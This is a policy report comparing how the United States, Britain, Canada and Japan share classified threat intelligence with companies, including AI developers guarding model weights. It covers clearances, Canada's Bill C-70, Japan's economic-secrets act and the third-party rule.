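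Because only citizens can get clearances, a company may be tempted to favor them for the whole security team, even where the law forbids it. A small cell reduces the temptation. If four of Larkfield's 60 security staff are in the cell, the other 56 don't need clearances. But an excellent Canadian analyst might still lose a promotion if Larkfield assumed that every senior manager had to be in the cell. Knake's rule that chief executives and directors need not be citizens would help with the most senior jobs. Larkfield could also let someone without a clearance run the security team while a deputy leads the cell, although the deputy would sometimes know things that the head of the team didn't.

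Collecting intelligence for companies also raises a diplomatic objection. Knake points out that the United States has opposed government spying for commercial gain, including in a 2015 agreement with China. Warning Larkfield about hackers in its own network is clearly defensive. But Anthropic also asked for systematic cooperation with the intelligence agencies to monitor "adversary capabilities", and advance knowledge of a Chinese competitor's next model would be commercially valuable. Officials would need to separate defensive warnings from commercially valuable intelligence, and Knake suggested that they do this by checking each company's requests.

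Finally, cleared staff and classified rooms would attract spies. A foreign intelligence service that already wants an AI company's weights would have another reason to recruit the company's employees if some of them also knew what the NSA had found. Knake notes that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who both had authorized access, leaked large amounts of classified material.

The danger depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each cleared employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, and the chances are independent. If five AI companies had five cleared defenders each, the chance of at least one leak a year would be about 2.5%. With 100 each, it would be about 39%. A company can reduce the damage by storing no intelligence reports in its SCIF and having the agency bring and remove them for each briefing. Hersman's center would be harder to protect this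 way, because it would hold information from several companies and agencies. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and companies' proprietary information, but a spy there could still learn which attacks the United States had detected and which it had missed.

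## How do allied governments warn technology companies?

Britain, Canada and Japan each have a different way of sharing secrets with people outside government. Britain brings company staff into an intelligence agency, Canada changed the law on what its security service may tell outsiders, and Japan created a clearance system for economic secrets. All three governments have published some figures on how much they use these methods, but not on whether a warning helped catch a spy.

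| Country | Who may hear secrets | Does citizenship matter? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Company staff with a clearance, including those on loan to the agency | Officials check nationality, and some posts are for citizens only, but foreigners can get clearances |
| Canada | Any person or organization the security service decides to tell | Not for the recipient, but the law restricts what the service may reveal about Canadians |
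| Japan | Vetted staff of certified companies that have a contract with a government agency | The law has no citizenship test, but investigators ask about relatives' nationalities |

### Britain borrows staff from companies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. Through its Industry 100 program, companies lend it employees for between one day a month and one day a week, and keep paying their salaries. Voice of America reported that the NCSC planned to have 100 people in the program by early 2018. The NCSC said it had 160 by October 2025, including 43 who had joined that year. Together they work roughly the same hours as eight to 32 full-time staff.

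All of them need a Security Check, the British clearance for regular access to Secret material. The clearance also allows occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material, according to the UK government's *SC guidance pack for applicants*. A long stay abroad can make the checks harder, but a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar", according to *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), recruitment advice from the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. So the Canadian analyst whom US rules exclude from Larkfield's briefings could apply for a clearance in London.

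People on loan can't take secrets back to their employers, so they are more useful for improving what the agency releases. Suppose the NCSC drafts an unclassified warning that hackers are getting into AI companies through "a contractor's remote-access software". An engineer on loan from Larkfield could point out something that an official who has never worked at an AI company might not realize: Larkfield has 40 contractors and six such programs, so the warning needs to name the software. But an engineer who comes in one day a week has only a one-in-five chance of being there when an urgent warning is drafted. Five engineers, each working a different day, would cover the week, and they could come from competing companies. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that competitors already work side by side in the loan program, according to openparliament.ca.

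The NCSC says its teams rated more than 80% of the participants as at least "valuable". Those teams receive the participants' help for free, and their ratings measure its value to the agency rather than to the companies. Participants have also contributed to Share and Defend, a system through which the NCSC gives internet providers data on harmful sites to block. The NCSC says it has brought in more AI expertise, but it doesn't say which companies supplied it.

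Cyber League is a less demanding option. Members must have a prominent role in cybersecurity and sell security products or services to British customers, according to the NCSC's *Cyber League*. Google's security business could probably qualify more easily than a startup that only develops AI models.

Britain also clears companies to do classified work on their own premises. Government Security Centres (2025) report that more than 700 sites have facility clearances. By February 2025, officials had approved the personnel security of 277 companies and planned to assess 107 more by November. According to the UK government's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), this approval determines whether a company may sponsor its staff for vetting. The process is for companies that do work at the Secret level or above, so an AI company that only wants warnings about spying may face the same obstacle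 as in the United States.

Most British technology companies are more likely to get general advice than a specific warning. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, publishes guidance called Secure Innovation with the NCSC. They advise young companies to put someone senior in charge of security, identify what a rival state would most want to steal, and check investors and partners before sharing anything with them. The other Five Eyes countries offer similar advice, which CSIS (2026), the Canadian security service, describes as "cost-effective best practices". This advice is public, but companies can't use it to find out whether they are targets.

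Britain's AI Security Institute works with leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly to test what their models can do. These contacts could help British agencies reach the right person quickly, though there is no public evidence that agencies use them to pass on warnings about spies.

### Canada changed what its spies may say

Until 2024, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) generally couldn't give a company classified information just to help it protect itself. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities* lists the exceptions. CSIS could share information with outsiders if it expected to collect new information in return, a principle it calls "give to get". It could also disclose information to reduce a specific threat. Otherwise, CSIS gave companies general, unclassified briefings.

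A 2024 Canadian law, Bill C-70, lets CSIS disclose information to any person or organization to build "resiliency" against threats. In the government's example, CSIS can now use classified information to tell a newly appointed minister in one of Canada's northern territories how and why a foreign state is targeting them. The listed conditions don't include a clearance, a contract or an emergency, so the power is much broader than the American provision for one-time read-ins.

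The main limit is that CSIS can't use this power to name a Canadian company or to reveal personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada. The original bill would have applied this limit even when the information was about the recipient. According to the debate on openparliament.ca, Parliament considered an amendment to let CSIS tell a company about threats to that company, such as a foreign state's interest in its technology. CSIS now says its power includes this exception.

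Suppose Larkfield were a Canadian company. CSIS could tell it that Country X's hackers were in its network and how they got in. If Orrin Cooling, the contractor whose password they stole, were also Canadian, CSIS couldn't name it, so Larkfield would again have 40 contractors to check. CSIS also couldn't name to Larkfield an engineer in Toronto whom a foreign service was trying to recruit. CSIS could warn the engineer, because the information would be about the person receiving it, but this would be a mistake if the engineer were already working for the foreign service.

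CSIS has two ways to give Larkfield the name. The public safety minister can approve the disclosure after finding that it is essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. CSIS must then report the disclosure to an independent review agency. Alternatively, CSIS can use its older power to reduce threats if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity is a threat and reasonably expects the disclosure to reduce that threat. CSIS may need a court warrant to use this power.

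CSIS's *Narwhal/IJF interview request* (2025), an email to journalists, says that the service made 28 resiliency disclosures in 2024, or about one a week after the law passed in June. The recipients included businesses, religious and ethnic communities, and other levels of government, and CSIS didn't say how many were technology companies. By October 2025, it had never used the route that requires the minister's approval. CSIS took 16 threat reduction measures in 2025, and these include direct disruption of threats as well as warnings to employers, so it can't have warned employers this way very often. Canada seems to have made it much easier to tell a company that it is a target than to tell it whom to investigate.

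CSIS also publishes warnings about recruitment. Its 2025 report says Chinese intelligence services had begun posting job advertisements through cover companies. Most applicants have no access to secrets, but their résumés can lead the spies to contacts who do. Another alert described pitch competitions that offer startups a chance at Chinese investment and ask for details of their patents, finances and staff. An AI company could use both warnings to train its employees without learning how CSIS discovered these methods.

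Business groups that get regular briefings include the Business Council of Canada's security working group and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, according to CSIS's *Deepening and expanding partnerships*. A proposed Canada Security Alliance Council would make such sharing more formal, but CSIS said in October 2025 that it was still a concept.

### Japan has a clearance system but no cleared companies

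Japan's clearance system for economic secrets took effect on May 16, 2025. The Government of Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) lets an agency designate unpublished information about essential services and supply chains as secret if a leak could harm national security. Each designation lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it.

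An agency may share classified information with a company that has suitable facilities and signs a contract. The employees who will handle the information must agree to an investigation of matters such as their finances, criminal records, mental health, alcohol use and relatives' nationalities. If an employee refuses, the agency tells the company. If an employee passes, the result is valid for ten years.

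Japan's act lets an agency share secrets with a company that needs to fix a weakness in an essential service or supply chain, under a contract that doesn't have to involve selling anything to the government. Unlike the American rules, the act comes close to making self-defense a sufficient reason for access to secrets. An AI company would still have to convince an agency that its models or computing systems were part of an essential service or supply chain. The act counts software among the products a vital supply chain can include, which would help its case.

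Nobody in the private sector used Japan's system in its first seven and a half months. Nine agencies designated 20 sets of information in 2025 but certified no companies and assessed no company employees, according to the Cabinet Office's first annual report on the system (2026). Agencies had requested investigations of 217 people, all officials, and only 18 had completed the process. Until May 2026, agencies could let other officials handle the information without an assessment, but this exception did not cover company employees.

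Some of the secrets would be relevant to a targeted company. The police designated information about foreign efforts to obtain secrets about essential services and supply chains. The Public Security Intelligence Agency, a domestic intelligence service, designated information about the plans of groups that threaten those services and supply chains. The government's outside advisers wanted to know why it had shared none of this with companies. They suggested checking whether companies knew about the system, whether the required facilities cost too much, and whether agencies wanted to share information. They also worried that agencies would set different standards for the same company.

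It is too early to call the system a failure. Britain's hundreds of cleared sites came from decades of defense work, and some Japanese defense contractors can already receive secrets under a separate 2013 law. But agencies don't necessarily share information just because the law allows it.

Japan's active cyber defense law may create more demand for clearances. Parliament enacted it the day the clearance system took effect, and it comes fully into force by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). The law lets the government collect communications data to look for attacks. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* explains that it also requires operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks and creates a council where they and technology suppliers exchange threat information with the government.

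Members of Japan's cyber defense council have to protect what they hear, and some will need clearances. The government may invite foreign companies but will limit what they can see, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. Japan's Cabinet Office lists 15 essential infrastructure sectors, including telecommunications, finance and electricity, but not AI development, so an AI company would probably have to join as a technology supplier. The council could still help AI companies indirectly. According to Nippon.com's *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, the government will be able to promptly ask infrastructure operators to deal with newly discovered software flaws, and AI companies depend on some of those operators.

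### When the secret belongs to another country

Intelligence services often learn about threats from each other. Under a long-standing custom called the third-party rule, a service doesn't pass on a partner's information, even to a company, without the partner's consent. Bill C-70 lets CSIS share classified information with companies, but if the NSA gave CSIS a report about hackers in a Toronto company's network, CSIS would still need the NSA's permission to share it with the company. US agencies work under the same constraint, and their rules let them leave a foreign partner's restricted information out of a tearline.

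A British Security Check can make someone eligible to read certain material from other countries, but the country that supplied a report can still refuse to let a company see it. Japan's act treats information from foreign governments as a separate category. At least three of the 20 designations in 2025 were in this category, including quantum technology information. The act usually limits secrecy to 60 years, but Japan can keep a foreign government's information secret for longer if that government made this a condition of sharing it.

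The NSA has even less reason to consider the Toronto company's losses than a California company's, and it has to trust CSIS to give the warning to someone careful. It may still agree to the warning, because it will want CSIS's help later and the same hackers may attack American companies.

Permission to release a report is harder to get when the report combines information from several partners. Suppose three partners each contributed a detail, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to its release. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three agree is about 51%. If they take three, five and seven days to answer, asking them one after another takes 15 days, while asking them all at once takes seven. CSIS has arrangements with foreign organizations in 158 countries and territories, so it may have to deal with partners that are much slower or less trustworthy than the NSA. Even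 asking can cause harm, because the request may reveal to a foreign government which company has been hacked.

The service that wants to give the warning can depend less on its partner by releasing its own details first and adding the partner's later. It can also look for its own evidence. If CSIS asked the Toronto company for its recent contractor logins and found the hackers among them, it could discuss what it found without quoting the NSA. But it would need a reason for the request that didn't reveal the NSA's report. Joint advisories avoid the problem because every partner approves the text before publication.

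### A warning to an overseas office

Leading American AI companies have offices in London, Tokyo and other foreign cities, so a foreign government may be the first to discover an attack on them. Suppose GCHQ learns from its own source that Country X's hackers have the password of an engineer in Larkfield's London office. The password also gives access to servers in California.

British officials give the London security manager, who has Security Check clearance, a Secret briefing on March 6. The manager can reset the password that afternoon, but can't email headquarters in California to explain why. The head of security there has an American clearance, but that alone doesn't permit the manager to pass on a British secret. If GCHQ tells the NSA, which tells the FBI, which tells headquarters, and each step takes two days, headquarters hears on March 12.

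The early warning could even make things worse, because the reset in London may alert the hackers and give them six days to set up another way into the California servers. GCHQ should arrange for both offices to get the warning at the same time, or give London an unclassified note it can forward to California immediately. If the hackers are about to copy the model weights, resetting the password at once may still be the better choice.

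The problem would be different in other countries.

| Office | What the host government could tell it | Obstacle to telling headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| London | Secret information, if someone there has a clearance and needs to know | Britain has to approve sharing the secret with California |
| Toronto | Classified information about the office itself, even if nobody has a clearance | CSIS may need the minister's approval to name the Canadian subsidiary to its American parent |
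| Tokyo | Designated secrets, once the office has a contract, approved facilities and vetted staff | The act generally bars the office from passing them on |

The Canadian limits on sharing names cover only Canadian citizens, permanent residents and people in Canada. CSIS could therefore give the Toronto office the name of an American engineer in California, but not the name of an American engineer working in Toronto. If the California engineer's name came from the NSA, American consent and privacy rules would still apply.

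In Japan, the agency could give the secret to the US government instead, because the act allows sharing with foreign governments that protect information equally well. The US government would then have to decide how to tell headquarters, and would face the same problems with American clearances and tearlines, which an unclassified warning would avoid.

If the intelligence originally came from the NSA, GCHQ or CSIS would need the NSA's permission before warning an American company's foreign office, so that office would be no easier to warn than headquarters. Asking could still help by reminding the NSA that the company was in danger and that another government was waiting for an answer.

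### Which methods could other countries copy?

Britain's loan program would be the easiest to copy because it needs no new law and a leading AI company could spare someone for a day a week. But it depends on a fairly small group of people who trust each other, and its 160 participants have to cover energy, finance, aviation and every other industry. If the United States copied it, only citizens could see classified material. A company with ten employees might be unable to spare anyone, so the agency would learn mostly about the needs of large companies. Small companies could still benefit if the participants made public warnings more useful.

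US agencies already have ways to warn companies, so they don't need the part of Canada's Bill C-70 that lets an agency talk to the private sector. But the United States could copy the idea of letting an agency share a secret with a targeted company even when the company has no classified contract and there is no immediate threat to life or the homeland. This would share more secrets with unvetted people. Canada lowers the risk to privacy by limiting the sharing of names and having an outside agency review disclosures, but these safeguards do less to protect sources. An agency might therefore use the power mostly for secrets that would do little damage if they leaked.

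Other countries should be slower to copy Japan's whole system, since no company had entered it by the end of 2025, but two parts look useful. One is the rule that a company's need to fix its own weaknesses can justify a contract for secret information. The other lets an agency rely on an investigation of an employee that the prime minister's office has already carried out for another agency, so the employee doesn't have to go through it twice. Neither requires Japan's particular list of economic secrets. They would help most where agencies already want to warn companies but paperwork stops them.
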